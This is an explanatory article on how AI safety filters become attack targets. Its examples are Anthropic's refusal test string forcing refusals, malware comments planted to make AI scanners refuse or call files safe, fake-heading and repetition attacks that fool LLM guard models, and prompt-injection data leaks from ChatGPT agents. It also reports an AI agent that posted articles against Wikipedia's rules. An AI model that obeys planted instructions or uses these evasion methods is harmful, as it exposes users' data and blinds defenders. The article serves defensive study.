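Anthropic's documentation included a string of characters that triggered a refusal whenever a developer sent it as a prompt. Starting with the Claude 4 models, a classifier refusal reached the developer's software as a stop code with no message for the user. The string let developers check that their software could handle this without having to write something that actually broke the rules.

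*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent that Anthropic's refusal string had disabled, compares the string to the EICAR test file. Antivirus programs detect this harmless file by design, so that people can confirm their scanner is working. People usually run the EICAR test on their own computers, but anyone could put Anthropic's string where somebody else's Claude would read it.

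Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where the string might turn up, including support tickets, error logs, wiki pages and group chats. The string could also reveal that a product ran on Claude, because other models were unlikely to react to it. Frichette attributes the danger to developers mixing untrusted text into their prompts, not to a vulnerability in Claude itself. This understates Anthropic's responsibility, because the company put a test control in the same channel as text from strangers, when a separate setting in the developer's request could have done the same job. A commenter on one of the blogs that spread the trick expected Anthropic to fix it in roughly this way.

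That blog belonged to a programmer who writes as Aphyr. Aphyr was receiving a lot of AI-generated spam and added the string to every page of the site, hoping to reduce it. When asked about a page that contained the string, Claude paused the chat and said that its safety filters had flagged the conversation. The method was unreliable, because Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, and it ignored the string in some kinds of formatting. One reader complained that publicity would lead someone to build a tool that removed the string. Aphyr suggested writing to Anthropic, since the company had published the string in its own documentation.

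Wikipedia editors used the string on an AI agent in March 2026. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an account named TomWikiAssist had been creating articles, which Wikipedia's rules forbid AI to do. When editors challenged it, the account replied that it was an agent built with Claude. An editor posted the string on the agent's talk page, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor then formally blocked the account. About a week later the agent answered a question on its talk page, and an editor tried the string again. It had no effect, and the agent posted a complaint about the editors' conduct.

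The agent's post describes how the first attack affected it. Each time its scheduled program fetched the talk page, the session ended. The logs showed policy violations but no errors, so the agent and its operator first suspected the agent's own behavior and removed its Wikipedia task, which did not fix the problem. They took twelve hours to find the string, and the operator then changed the code to replace it before it reached the model. An AI agent is an unusual source, but The Wikipedian reports that an editor found evidence of a code change between the two attempts. Gizmodo wrote that the string "didn't work", which fits the second attempt but not the first.

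According to the post, the delay happened because the sessions ended silently. But the agent's software had probably received the stop code and not checked for it.

### Why one entry could keep a conversation refusing

Removing the Wikipedia task did not help because the string was already in the agent's saved history. A language model doesn't retain a conversation between requests, so the application stores the messages and resends them all with each new one. The classifier then checks them all again.

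Suppose a customer pastes an error log into the twelfth message of a support chat, and the log contains the string. The classifier blocks that message, so the customer writes "never mind, what are your opening hours?" The application sends this harmless question together with the twelve earlier messages, so the classifier finds the string again and blocks the question too. Retrying or rewording the question doesn't help. In a group chat, the customer's message would also cause everyone else's messages to be blocked.

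Anthropic's documentation had warned developers to remove or change the refused message before continuing, because the refusals would otherwise go on. Applications that did so lost one message, while those that just retried could lose the whole conversation until someone cleaned it up. Frichette also advised filtering out the string before it reached the model and setting an alert for sudden rises in refusals.

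Frichette reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had stopped the string from causing the refusal, but he does not explain what the company changed. In the meantime, people had put the string to other uses, and at least one piece of malware had included it.

The test string is the clearest case of a safety measure that can itself be used for an attack. The attacker did not have to find a weakness in the classifier, because it responded to the string as documented. Not everyone who used the string was malicious. Aphyr wanted less spam, and the Wikipedia editors were enforcing their rules against an uninvited bot.

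### When a refusal does serious harm

Most forced refusals are only a nuisance. If Claude refuses to discuss one of Aphyr's posts, the user can still open the page and read it. The Wikipedia agent's operator lost some time, and Wikipedia lost nothing its editors wanted. But a robot that stops while bringing someone a walker leaves that person waiting, perhaps unable to get up. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated refusals by services in finance and healthcare could cost people money or harm their health.

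Anthropic now advises developers to set up a fallback model for refused requests, which should help when a trigger exploits the quirks of one filter, as the altered photographs did. A fallback would have helped less against the test string, which affected Claude models generally. Even when the fallback model answers, the attacker has still prevented the user from using the main model.

A forced refusal is most dangerous when the blocked task is a safety check. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik considers an automated audit in which a language model reads a document and decides which checks to run. If the document contains the test string, the model stops before choosing any. The record may look like a normal completion, so a program that doesn't recognise the refusal could mark the document as passed. Someone who writes a bad document would then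 have used a false positive to get it past a check, as a jailbreaker does with a false negative. Frichette describes a similar trick in which users put the string in their own sessions to escape a bot that enforces a company's rules.

Olejnik recommends marking such an audit as incomplete and running it again by another method, such as a filter that doesn't use a language model. He also advises checking each document separately, so that one refusal cannot stop a whole batch. With those precautions, planting the string would draw attention to the document its author wanted to hide.

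## How have malware authors tried to turn AI refusals to their advantage?

In 2026, several groups of attackers added text to their malware, apparently to make AI models stop examining it. Security teams had started using language models to read suspicious code because the models can often explain what deliberately scrambled code does. Scanners that look for fixed patterns tend to struggle with such code.

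*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) explains that an AI scanner usually instructs a model to act as a malware analyst, then pastes in the suspicious file. The model receives both as one run of text and can't reliably tell where the instruction ends and the file begins, so plain English in the file can influence it. Attackers often put this English in comments, the notes that programmers leave in code. The computer skips them when it runs the program, but the model reads them.

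Some attackers write a comment arguing that the file is harmless, hoping for a false "safe" verdict. Others fill the comment with text that sets off the AI company's safety filter, so the scanner gets a refusal instead of a verdict. This is a forced false positive, like those caused by altered photographs or Anthropic's test string. As in Olejnik's example of the automated audit, the file gets through only if the scanner treats a refusal as a pass.

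### Comments that asked for a "safe" verdict

In the earliest known comments of this kind, attackers claimed that the file was harmless. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces them to FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top told AI tools that the script only generated prime numbers, though nothing in it did so. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at the security group Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different attackers. This shows that the trick is easy to copy, but it doesn't establish whether it worked. TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way to tell AI-based detection* describes another early attempt, which failed.

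The most detailed measurements come from Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (April 2026). Cloudflare runs small programs, called Workers, for its customers. In March its researchers found one containing thousands of lines of notices to AI, in several languages, claiming that the code was safe. Like the FRUITSHELL comment, these notices were meant to produce a false "safe" verdict rather than a refusal.

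The researchers tested the idea by scattering different numbers of notices through 100 scripts that they had confirmed as malicious or abusive. They then asked seven models to classify the scripts, making 18,400 calls in all.

| Scripts tested | Share flagged as malicious |
|---|---|
| Without notices, average of all models | 67.3% |
| Notices make up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Notices make up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
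| Files over 3 MB, with or without notices | 12% to 18% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few notices can deceive a model but a large number expose the attack. File size may explain much of this pattern, however. If each notice is 100 characters long, twenty make up less than 1% of a file only if the file is larger than about 200 KB, and a thousand make up more than 25% only if the original script is smaller than about 300 KB. The models flagged nearly all scripts under 500 KB even without notices, so the notices may explain little of the 99%. The larger files in the other group may likewise explain some of the drop to 53.3%.

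Results for individual models are firmer because they compare detection across the same scripts. With 20 notices, one of the cheaper models flagged 67% of the scripts, down from 90%. Small numbers of notices barely affected one of the leading models, but 1,000 notices raised its detection rate from 67% to 76%. Every script in the collection was malicious or abusive, so the study can't show whether a model that flagged more of them was better at recognizing harmful scripts or just more likely to flag any script.

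With 1,000 or more notices, two of the leading models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare excluded malformed responses when it calculated how detection varied with the proportion of notices. That is reasonable in a study of false verdicts, but it leaves out the outcome sought by an attacker who is trying to trigger a refusal.

### The Hades packages

In early June 2026 the security company Socket reported a wave of malicious packages, part of a campaign called Hades, on PyPI, the public library where Python programmers download code. The first wave included 37 malicious files across 19 packages, according to The Hacker News (2026). Socket reported 23 more package versions the next day, according to SC Media.

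The attackers tampered with established bioinformatics packages, including some for describing patients' symptoms. They also published packages aimed at developers of AI tools, and others whose names misspelled popular ones, such as "rsquests" for "requests". The malware searched infected computers for passwords, cloud keys and the credentials that programmers use to publish code. The attackers could use the publishing credentials to release infected versions of the victim's own packages.

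Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a long comment at the start of the main malicious file. The comment contained fake system instructions and text on forbidden weapons topics. Socket believes the attackers were targeting scanners that pass the beginning of a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database, also describes the text as a way to trigger refusals.

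The security company StepSecurity found that the same campaign also included a prompt telling any model that read the file to report the package as clean. A model that refuses can't also report the package as clean, so the attackers were presumably trying to get past different kinds of scanner.

Socket does not name any scanner that the comment stopped. According to a summary on Plushcap, Socket's own AI system detected the first wave. If those packages already contained the comment, it didn't stop that system. Socket also published its AI scanner's correct analysis of a later package, but that package lacked the file with the comment, so the result isn't evidence of whether the trick works.

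### The model's judgment and the filter around it

Cohen, a researcher at the software company JFrog, found a similar sample on npm, the equivalent library for JavaScript. It came from the same family of self-spreading malware, Shai-Hulud. He gave the file to several models in the ways people normally use them, including through chatbots, APIs and a coding agent, and by running a model on his own computer.

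Claude blocked the analysis every time, no matter how he supplied the file. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but Gemini blocked the response when he used the direct connection. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen all read the whole file and flagged both the malicious code and the planted text.

Cohen argues that the blocked models were analysing the malware correctly, but a separate filter discarded their answers. As the answers appeared on the screen, he could see that they identified the suspicious code and even the planted prompt before a refusal replaced the unfinished text. These partial answers support his explanation, because a refusal from the model itself would be unlikely to start with a correct analysis.

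When a security team chooses a scanner, it matters whether the model misunderstood the file or a filter discarded the model's correct answer. A more capable model might help with the first problem, but it wouldn't help with the second if it were behind the same filter. The two Gemini results suggest that the same model can be useful or useless for this work depending on how the team connects to it.

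Moving the planted text would not help much either. Cohen says a filter that assesses the whole input would react to the same text at the end of the file. Putting the text first matters only for a scanner that reads the file in order, because it then refuses before it reaches any code.

Cohen's test shows that planted text can stop commercial models from delivering an analysis, but it covers one file and the settings in use at the time. He gives no success rate over repeated trials and expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters. He also tested the models on their own rather than as part of complete security products, which may try another method after a refusal.

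### A script used against a target in Ukraine

Later that summer, the security company ESET found the same idea in a targeted attack in Ukraine. Early in the attack, UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used a script meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings in further malware. One comment in the script contained text on a forbidden weapons topic and had no effect when the script ran.

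ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) reports that UAC-0099 usually targets the transport and energy sectors. The group has also passed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

ESET infers the comment's purpose from its content and position. The inference is reasonable because the text has no function in the program and is the kind of request that language models are known to decline. In other recent attacks, UAC-0099 checked whether the victim's computer was running tools that analysts use to take programs apart or watch network traffic. A group that looks for those tools might well expect an AI scanner too. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the comment doesn't prove that the group knew its target had one.

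### How often does it work?

These cases show what the attackers wanted, but none of the reports measures how often planted text made a scanner in real use let malware through. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reporting doesn't name any model or product that GuardBreaker defeated.

The nearest figure comes from Fetterman, whose team studied 84 malware samples containing text meant to influence AI analysis. The best techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, which is high enough to worry a company that relies on a model alone. The figure doesn't estimate how often malware with such a comment gets past a company's defences, because it describes the most successful techniques in a test and covers attempts to influence AI analysis in general, not just attempts to cause refusals.

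The lack of confirmed successes isn't very reassuring, because researchers could only write about files that somebody had caught. If a scanner refused to read a malicious package and then let it through, the company might never find out, and nobody would count the case.

Text planted to trigger a refusal can also make malware easier to detect. Fetterman points out that the text must be readable for a language model to understand it, so an ordinary program can search for it. A comment about weapons in a package for handling dates would look odd to anyone. Suppose 50 companies in 1,000 use a scanner that passes refused files, while the other 950 search for planted text. The comment would help the attacker against the 50 but make the malware easier to catch at the rest. An attacker who wants to infect as many computers as possible might accept that, but one who wants to stay hidden for months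 probably should not.

### Do strict refusals weaken defenders?

John Scott-Railton, a security researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, argues that aggressive refusals create blind spots for defenders. David Bianco, writing for Cisco Talos, makes a similar case. An attacker normally has to avoid notice at every step, but if the defender's AI agent refuses to continue an investigation, the attacker gains time, even if the system correctly passes the case to a human. Bianco wants security teams to set their own filters and be able to lift particular restrictions when authorized.

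Socket responds that the planted comment is "not a magical bypass". Pattern matching still works on the rest of the file, and so do tools that unscramble code or watch what a program does. Schneier (2026) quoted this assessment in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*. Cohen also found several warning signs that could be detected without AI, including code set to run automatically when someone installed a package that supposedly contained only type definitions. On this view, the fault lies in a scanner that treats a refusal as clearance, since a refusal doesn't show whether the file is safe.

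Events in June give this reply some support. According to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, the company quarantined six Hades packages within 30 minutes of their publication. The attackers had uploaded them with Bun, a JavaScript tool rarely used to publish Python code. In another attack with related malware, The Hacker News reports, the attacker twice failed to get a malicious file past a project's automatic checks because the file broke the project's Python formatting rules.

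But an attacker can use the normal upload tool and format the code properly next time. Teams began using language models partly because conventional tools miss some scrambled code. A scanner may still catch the malware without its model's analysis, but it loses the tool best suited to the hardest files.

Loosening safety filters would not remove the problem, because attackers can also stop an analysis without triggering a filter. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes Mac malware that the research group SentinelLabs linked to North Korea. The malware contained 38 fake system messages about expired access, memory errors and similar faults, meant to make an AI agent stop its analysis. ESET mentions another package that repeated one harmless phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would reach its input limit before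 it got to the malicious code. A scanner that lets unexamined files through would be vulnerable to both tricks even if its model never refused anything on safety grounds.

The critics of the scanners are therefore right about how malware gets through, but Bianco's point about delay still stands. Suppose a team scans 10,000 packages a day and its model refuses 20. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each refused package, that is five hours of work. An attacker who publishes 200 worthless packages with the same planted text adds another 50 hours, and the one dangerous package may wait in the queue. Automatic tools could clear many of these files, but a team under attack may not have time to wait for the rest to be checked.

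It is harder to say how an AI company should loosen its filter. If the filter ignored forbidden requests whenever they appeared inside a file under analysis, jailbreakers would put their requests inside files. The company could relax the rules for people who say they work in security, but attackers also claim to work in security. IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* reports that Cisco Talos examined real prompts from attackers and found that simply claiming to have permission was usually enough to make a model comply. Nick Biasini of Talos told IT Brew that a model can't be allowed to refuse its user during an incident. He also found it hard to see how companies could support legitimate security research while keeping criminals from doing the same work.

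## What changes when the filter is itself a language model?

A judge model receives its written policy and the text under review in a single input, so an attacker can try to mislead it much as malware authors tried to mislead AI scanners.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a judge that anyone can download. The developer supplies a policy, such as a gaming forum's rule about posts on cheating, and the model reasons in writing before deciding whether a post breaks it. *Shieldstral 1.0*, from the French company Mistral, describes a smaller judge that skips the reasoning and answers a question about the text with a single "yes" or "no". The developer can use the probability the model assigned to each answer as a score and set a threshold.

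### Rules that a developer can rewrite

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels, so a new rule requires new labels and more training. With a judge model, the developer only has to edit the policy. This helps when a new kind of harm appears before anyone has collected examples of it. It also lets one model serve very different customers. As The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* points out, content suitable for a cybersecurity tool could be harmful on a mental health platform.

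The flexibility of a language model filter takes computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches. In areas such as biology, it saves money by running small, fast classifiers first and sending only the texts they flag to the reasoning model. A harmful text that the small classifiers miss never reaches that model.

A language model used as a filter isn't always more accurate than a trained classifier. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models under several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The 120b model was correct 46.3% of the time and the 20b model 43.6%, slightly better than the general model GPT-5 Thinking. But OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples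 can still do better.

Judges also have weaknesses that attackers can exploit, for three separate reasons: the policy and the judged text share one channel, the judge may have the same blind spots as the model it protects, and its verdict may depend on features unrelated to harm.

### When a judge assesses the wrong text

Headings can mark which part of the input is the policy and which part is under review, but for many LLM judges the headings are ordinary text, so an attacker can include fake headings in the text under review.

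In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) tested an attack on five publicly available guards. The attack left a harmful request in place but got the guard to assess a harmless passage instead. The attacker controlled only the text under review and saw no scores. The table shows the share of harmful texts each guard would still catch under attack, assuming that any text it missed without an attack would also get through with one.

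| Guard | No attack | Attack chosen before the test | Strongest of 52 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 50.0% | 14.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 28.0% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 89.3% | 16.3% | 5.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 56.5% | 16.0% | 0% |

The last column slightly overstates the danger because Kanwat picked the strongest attack on each guard after seeing the results. The study also measured only whether the guard passed the text, not whether the model behind it complied. Even so, an attacker who knew which guard a service used could have got most harmful texts past it, and ShieldGemma missed 72% of them without any attack.

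A command to disregard the harmful request got none of 75 requests past Shieldstral, while the full attack, which includes a substitute passage, got all of them through. In a smaller test, the attack failed when the substitute passage was also harmful, so Shieldstral seems to have applied its policy correctly but to the wrong passage. This explains why telling it in the policy to ignore instructions in the text made no difference. On ShieldGemma, however, a harmful substitute worked about as well as a harmless one, so the added text probably confused the model in some more general way.

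gpt-oss-safeguard should have been harder to fool. It keeps the policy in a system message, a part of the input that users can't write in, and OpenAI trained it to give that part priority. Kanwat's attack still cleared 71.7% of the texts it had flagged. OpenAI's own tests had shown a related weakness. When a user's message tried to make the models say something the system message forbade, they scored 0.728 and 0.512 for resistance, below the 0.780 and 0.639 of the general models they came from. OpenAI considered this less important because it doesn't recommend the safeguard models for chatting with users. But their purpose is to read text that strangers have written, so they need this resistance at least as much as a chatbot does.

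A judge that withstands an attack on one task may fail on another. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested JEV, a judge that receives its input in structured fields. The same forgeries that never got past JEV when it screened users' requests made it miss 19% to 29% of the phishing emails it would otherwise have flagged. Although Llama Guard 3 was built for safety screening, a single added statement made it miss 62% of the phishing it normally caught.

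### Does a judge miss what the model misses?

McCauley and Schulz (2025), in *Same Model, Different Hat*, argue that a judge of the same type as the model it guards will be vulnerable to the same attacks. They work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, and they tested the Guardrails toolkit that OpenAI had released four days earlier. They used its default settings, in which GPT-4.1 mini judges each prompt and the toolkit blocks prompts at a confidence threshold of 0.7. The toolkit's instructions to the judge are public.

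The judge flagged the first jailbreak with 95% confidence. When the jailbreak also included text aimed at the judge, the judge reported a confidence just below the threshold, and the harmful answer came through. In a second demonstration, similar text on a web page got an AI agent to try to send out a secret. Each attack was demonstrated only once, so the success rates are unknown.

The demonstrations support a narrower conclusion than the one McCauley and Schulz draw. The judge detected the original jailbreak, so it didn't share the main model's vulnerability to it. It failed only when the text addressed it directly. A judge from another company would have read that text too, but McCauley and Schulz did not test one.

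A comparison of ten public guards from Meta, Google, IBM and others provides better evidence of shared blind spots. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran them on 1,445 prompts, and 291 defeated at least seven guards. If the guards had failed independently, at the rates Young measured for each, only about 140 prompts would have defeated that many. Similar training data could explain the overlap, though some prompts may be hard for any guard.

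Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the published test prompts correctly, the best result of any guard, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Young suggests that its training data may have included the published prompts. The new prompts were also nearly all attacks, while the published set included hundreds of harmless conversations, which a guard can classify correctly just by letting everything through. This difference explains most of the larger Llama Guard 3's fall from 51.1% to 24.8%, but not Qwen3Guard's fall. At its overall error rates, Qwen3Guard would have scored about 83% on the new prompts.

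It is also debatable whether some of the new prompts are attacks. Young gives "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" as an example of a prompt that guards miss, but many developers would want a filter to allow that question. The low scores on new prompts therefore partly reflect disagreement about what a filter should block.

Two of the guards sometimes answered a harmful request instead of judging it. NVIDIA's Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its responses and one of IBM's Granite models in 11.1%, and their answers included disinformation articles and scripts for manipulating people. Young attributes this failure, which a keyword list can't have, to the guards' earlier training as general assistants. The harmful text would reach the user only if the application passed on the guard's output, but either way the application would have no verdict, as when a malware scanner's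 model refuses.

### Repetition and apologies

Repeating a malicious prompt many times can make a guard classify it as harmless, even though the prompt is no safer. *Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine small guards, and five changed their verdict from malicious to harmless on between 8% and 92% of 100 prompts, depending on the guard. The attacker only needed to submit text and see the verdict. The weakness isn't peculiar to language models, since four of the seven conventional trained classifiers tested also had it. Of the two guards built on Qwen language models, one changed its verdict on 39% of the prompts and the other on none.

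Many small guard models are trained on texts of at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, and the changes appeared in much longer texts. A developer could limit the guard to the first 512 tokens, but this would leave the rest of a long document unchecked.

He and colleagues also tested whether the repeated prompts still worked on the model behind the guard. GPT-4.1 mini accepted 41 of the 71 prompts that got past Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The researchers report that Llama 3.1 8B accepted 33, but their detailed breakdown lists 33 rejections and only 13 acceptances, which would make the attack much weaker against that model.

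An answer's tone can also affect how a model judges it. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) asked language models which of two answers was safer and found that apologetic wording swayed most of them. Models that agreed more often with human raters weren't necessarily harder to sway. The template a developer puts around the prompt can change the result too. In Young's tests, ShieldGemma's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template, while Qwen3Guard's barely changed.

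Researchers often use language models to judge whether a jailbreak worked, so unreliable judges make attacks harder to measure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance, on average, on answers produced under attack. They tended to overstate the attackers' success. McKenzie's group also used a grading model to measure the success rates it reported for its layered attack.

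### How much depends on access

The attacks on judges described so far didn't require the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which small changes in wording will change the verdict. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, did this to Llama Guard 2 and succeeded on 80.45% of 2,000 statements. Attacks they built on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, worked on Llama Guard 2 only 1.8% to 14.6% of the time.

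An average of this kind hides the most important cases. In one collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, 31% to 42% of the attacks on toxic statements carried over. That rate matters more than the average to someone who wants to post hate speech, because the average also counts harmless statements that get the wrong label. Keeping a judge's weights private therefore helps, but less than the averages suggest, and an outsider may be able to build a closer copy from the judge's verdicts.

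Access to the weights can help a defender too. The researchers switched off one of Llama Guard 2's 1,024 attention heads, the components that relate words to each other. The model's accuracy on the altered statements rose from 3.3% to 40.6%. They had not yet measured the effect on ordinary text, and an attacker who knew about the change could search for new wording.

### Choosing a different model as judge

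A developer worried about shared blind spots can use a judge from a different family than the main model, or add a second judge. This may help, because the statement that fooled Llama Guard 3 in *Same Attack, Different Judge* had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2, and Kanwat found that the most effective attack varied from guard to guard. But none of these studies tried to fool two judges with one text, and the overlap in Young's results suggests that a second judge would miss many of the same prompts.

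The developer also has to pay for a second model and accept its mistakes. In Kanwat's tests, Shieldstral wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless texts and ShieldGemma 2.8%. A service that blocked whatever either model flagged would therefore block between 6.7% and 9.5% of harmless texts. That is a lot of wrongly blocked text to accept in return for a second model that misses most harmful texts.

### Marking off the judged text

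Another approach is to mark where the judged text begins and ends with special tokens that no user can type. Kanwat added such markers to Shieldstral, but they didn't help on their own because the model had never learned what they meant. The attack got 76.8% of flagged texts cleared with the markers and 75.0% without them.

Training worked much better. Kanwat trained the guard to score a whole text at least as high as its most harmful part. This cut the attack's success rate to between 0.8% and 1.6%, even with new versions of the attack. The training took about 17 minutes on one graphics card. Adding the markers to the trained guard made little difference in this test.

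An adaptive automated search that could see the trained guard's score and make up to 300 queries per text still got 47 of 50 harmful texts past it, or 34 of 50 when the guard also had the markers. Many of the successful attacks used arrangements that the training had rarely covered. For 26 of the 47 texts, the search could also succeed by adding ordinary harmless text that didn't imitate the guard's format, so part of the remaining weakness was the guard's sensitivity to irrelevant features. Hiding the score would make such a search harder. Kanwat advises developers to train the guard but never to act on its verdict alone.

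The training barely changed Shieldstral's accuracy on ordinary text, though the test was too small to rule out a modest loss. It did more harm to Llama Guard 3, which afterward wrongly flagged 22.5% of harmless texts containing something that resembled a second judging task, up from 2.4%.

In one version of the training, Kanwat trained Shieldstral to give a text the same score as the original alone, whatever was added after it. The guard then flagged only 0.8% of harmless texts with harmful material added, whereas the untrained guard had flagged all of them.

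A simpler defence is to block any text that looks like an imitation of the judge's format. Kanwat's version needed no training, but it let through 23.2% of new attacks, mostly in languages its pattern list did not cover. It also contributed to wrongful flags on 58.6% of harmless forms, chat logs and similar documents. Anthropic avoids the problem in its coding agent by removing tool outputs before the judge reads the record. A filter can't remove a web page or an email that it has to judge.

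### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It returns a score, not a written answer, so instructions in the text can't simply dictate its output. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that probes need little extra compute because they reuse work the main model has already done and don't need a second language model to read the text.

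In a preliminary comparison, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes were more accurate than both small guard models and much larger language models used as judges. Cunningham's team reports that the errors of a probe and an external classifier are more independent of each other than those of two external classifiers, which is what a developer needs from a second layer.

Probes also have irrelevant triggers. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) examined one that detects high-stakes conversations. Without access to the probe's internals, the researchers found that legal boilerplate about a cheap purchase could trigger it, while a dry, procedural description of a serious administrative task could go undetected. The paper also cites earlier work in which attackers with full access reliably hid unsafe content from probes.

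Even a developer with access to the activations has to train a probe for that model and retrain it when the policy changes. For a rule that changes every week, a judge model may be the better choice despite its cost.

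## Why does a fix so often leave or create another target?

When someone reports a way past a filter, the developer has one working attack to study and knows little about any others. A patch based on that attack can go wrong in five ways. It can stop the reported attack without removing its cause, add a component that has weaknesses of its own, or reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. It can also show attackers what was wrong, or send them to a route that it doesn't cover. One patch can do several of these at once.

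### Stopping the example but not the cause

OpenAI had to repair the same kind of leak in ChatGPT twice in 2025. *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes the first attack, which the security company Radware found in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can browse the web and read a user's email. An attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim asked for a summary of the inbox, the agent followed those instructions, collected private details and added them to a web address, which it then visited. The attacker ran the website, so they could read the details in the requested address. The victim didn't have to click on anything. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer had no suspicious traffic to inspect.

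OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could open them only exactly as supplied. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports a second attack that got around this restriction. The attacker supplied complete addresses, and the agent leaked the private information through which ones it opened. Similarly, a prisoner allowed to send only printed postcards could pass on a message by agreeing with a friend beforehand what each picture means.

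The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* gives the dates for the first attack, and Radware gives those for the second.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Radware reports ShadowLeak to OpenAI |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI says it has fixed ShadowLeak |
| 3 September 2025 | OpenAI marks the report as resolved |
| 26 September 2025 | Radware reports ZombieAgent |
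| 16 December 2025 | OpenAI fixes ZombieAgent |
| 8 January 2026 | Radware publishes its account |

Radware therefore had a successor ready 23 days after OpenAI closed the first report, and OpenAI took another 81 days to fix it.

Both attacks worked because the agent read text from strangers, had access to private data and could contact outside websites. OpenAI had no patch that would reliably keep a model from following instructions in an email, so it was reasonable to try to stop the agent from sending data out instead. But the fix was too narrow. It blocked only addresses that the agent had altered, although a visit to any address could do harm if it revealed something private.

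Another OpenAI rule was just as narrow. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service such as Gmail, it could not use its long-term memory in the same chat. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and a connected service afterward, which allowed an attacker to plant instructions that ChatGPT would follow in later chats.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026), a separate advisory, calls AI companies' guardrails "largely rule-based and reactive". Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in saying this, but these two rules fit the description. OpenAI could also have foreseen the second attack. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, the post's author had described the same idea in 2023.

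OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) sets out a broader rule. The agent opens an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the agent has to try another site or ask the user. This prevents the agent from automatically opening an address that an attacker invented for one victim. Embrace The Red calls this a significant improvement, though small amounts of information can still leak through which public pages the agent opens. The rule also doesn't stop the agent from obeying a stranger's email in other ways.

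There is no good evidence that either attack harmed anyone outside the research. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that data theft had already occurred, but it names no victim, and Radware's technical account describes only demonstrations. In a press release, Radware (2026) said that attackers were already exploiting the "blind spot" that AI agents create, but the release's legal notice lists that claim as an example of a forward-looking statement, a category meant for predictions. Still, a victim would have been unlikely to notice such a theft, so the lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring.

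A developer can often recognise a patch of this kind because its description mentions details of the reported attack, such as the form of an address or the order of two steps, but not the harm. Another sign is that the next attack needs only a small change. ZombieAgent, for example, kept ShadowLeak's email, hidden instructions and visits to the attacker's website, and changed only how the visits carried the data.

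Patches against particular wordings have the same limitation. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that researchers in Italy had got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems with poetic language. One of the researchers, Piercosma Bisconti, said poetry was only one of many styles that would work.

### Adding a part that attackers can use

A filter sometimes blocks something so popular that the developer can't wait to retrain the filter. Adding an exemption is quicker, but it weakens the filtering of everything that qualifies, and an attacker may be able to make something harmful qualify.

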